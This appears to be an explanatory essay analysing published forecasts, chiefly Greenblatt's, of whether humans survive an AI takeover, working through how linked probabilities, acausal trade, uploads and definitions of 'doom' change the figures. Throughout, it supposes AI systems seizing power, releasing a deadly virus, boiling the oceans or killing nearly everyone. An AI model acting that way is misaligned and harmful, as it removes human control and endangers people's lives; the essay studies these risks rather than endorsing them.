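Forecasters also disagree about what counts as a motivation. A critic commenting on the Redwood Research notes points out that a billionth of the endowment could be an entire galaxy, which an AI might value much more than Earth. Similarly, someone who slightly enjoys apples but always prefers peaches may never buy an apple. Greenblatt replies that he means caring enough to give up that billionth, even after learning what else the AI could do with it. An AI that prefers to have humans around only if it gives up nothing does not count towards his 85 per cent. Anyone who includes such AIs in the 85 per cent must assign a much higher probability to the motivation failing.

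### When the guesses are linked

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the events are independent, or if each figure already takes the earlier ones into account. Greenblatt's three dangers are probably linked. An AI with no concern for people would be more likely both to release a deadly virus during its takeover and to boil the oceans afterwards. The dangers would then overlap, and the chance that at least one causes extinction would be lower than 22.5 per cent. If the two smaller dangers occurred only in futures where expansion would have killed everyone anyway, the total would be 15 per cent.

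Links between reasons for hope have the opposite effect. In a later comment, Greenblatt gives a 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gives a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody pays more for some other outcome. If both conditions hold and the two reasons are independent, the chance of at least one is

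1 − (0.65 × 0.25) = 0.84

which is close to his original 85 per cent. But Greenblatt agrees that the reasons are linked. If humans, after careful thought, would not pay to rescue other humans, that would make both kind AIs and generous buyers less likely. If AIs cared only in futures where trade would already protect people, the chance of at least one reason would be 75 per cent.

The conditions on trade matter even more. If there were only a 50 per cent chance that they held, the chance that trade would provide enough incentive would be 37.5 per cent. Assuming the two reasons are independent, the chance that at least one applies would then fall to 59 per cent, and the chance of extinction would rise to about 46 per cent.

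### Who counts as a survivor

Greenblatt counts willing uploads as alive, so his 77.5 per cent chance of avoiding extinction could include futures with no biological humans. If everyone were an upload in a third of the futures without extinction, the chance that biological humans survived would be two-thirds of 77.5 per cent, or about 52 per cent.

One participant in the discussion thinks uploading is more likely because an AI could sell stored minds to a wider range of aliens. Greenblatt expects people's own wishes to influence the AI more, since keeping them physically alive takes few extra resources. He says that counting uploads made without consent as deaths doesn't change his figures much. But he later says that uncertainty about what counts as extinction caused much of the change in his views.

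The number of survivors also matters. If an AI killed nearly everyone and kept a thousand people in a space station, Greenblatt would not call it extinction, but Levin would group it with extinction. Most people asking about their own chances would be more interested in expected deaths than in whether the outcome counts as extinction.

### No estimate for a meaningful share

None of these forecasters gives a probability that humans would receive a meaningful share of the endowment. Greenblatt's 30 per cent chance of a large motivation concerns how much of the endowment an AI would be willing to use to keep people alive, which may be far more than they would receive. If an AI was willing to use a thousandth of it, which is 20 million galaxies, but could keep people alive with a billionth, it would have no reason to give them the rest.

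His definition of takeover also leaves out some of the most promising ways for humans to get a larger share, such as deals that the AIs largely honour. The nearest published figure is the 5 per cent that *Stratified Utopia* gives its layered future, but that estimate is for a compromise between value systems, not for what biological humans would receive after a takeover.

An estimate would need at least three parts: the chance that humans survive, the chance that the AI then gives them a meaningful share, and the chance that they keep it. With purely illustrative figures of 77, 5 and 50 per cent, the result is

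0.77 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.019

or about 2 per cent. Even if survival were certain, it would rise only to 2.5 per cent.

General forecasts of "doom" often do not show this difference. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, asked people which outcomes they would count as doom after the arrival of human-level AI. About 80 per cent of the 21 respondents did not count losing power to AI as doom. One respondent gave a 15 per cent chance of mass deaths and a 60 per cent chance that humans would lose power without mass deaths. That person's probability of doom is 15 per cent under the majority's definition and 75 per cent if losing power counts.

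Identical numbers can be just as misleading when they refer to different outcomes. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Greenblatt's 25 per cent is the probability of extinction alone, given an AI takeover.
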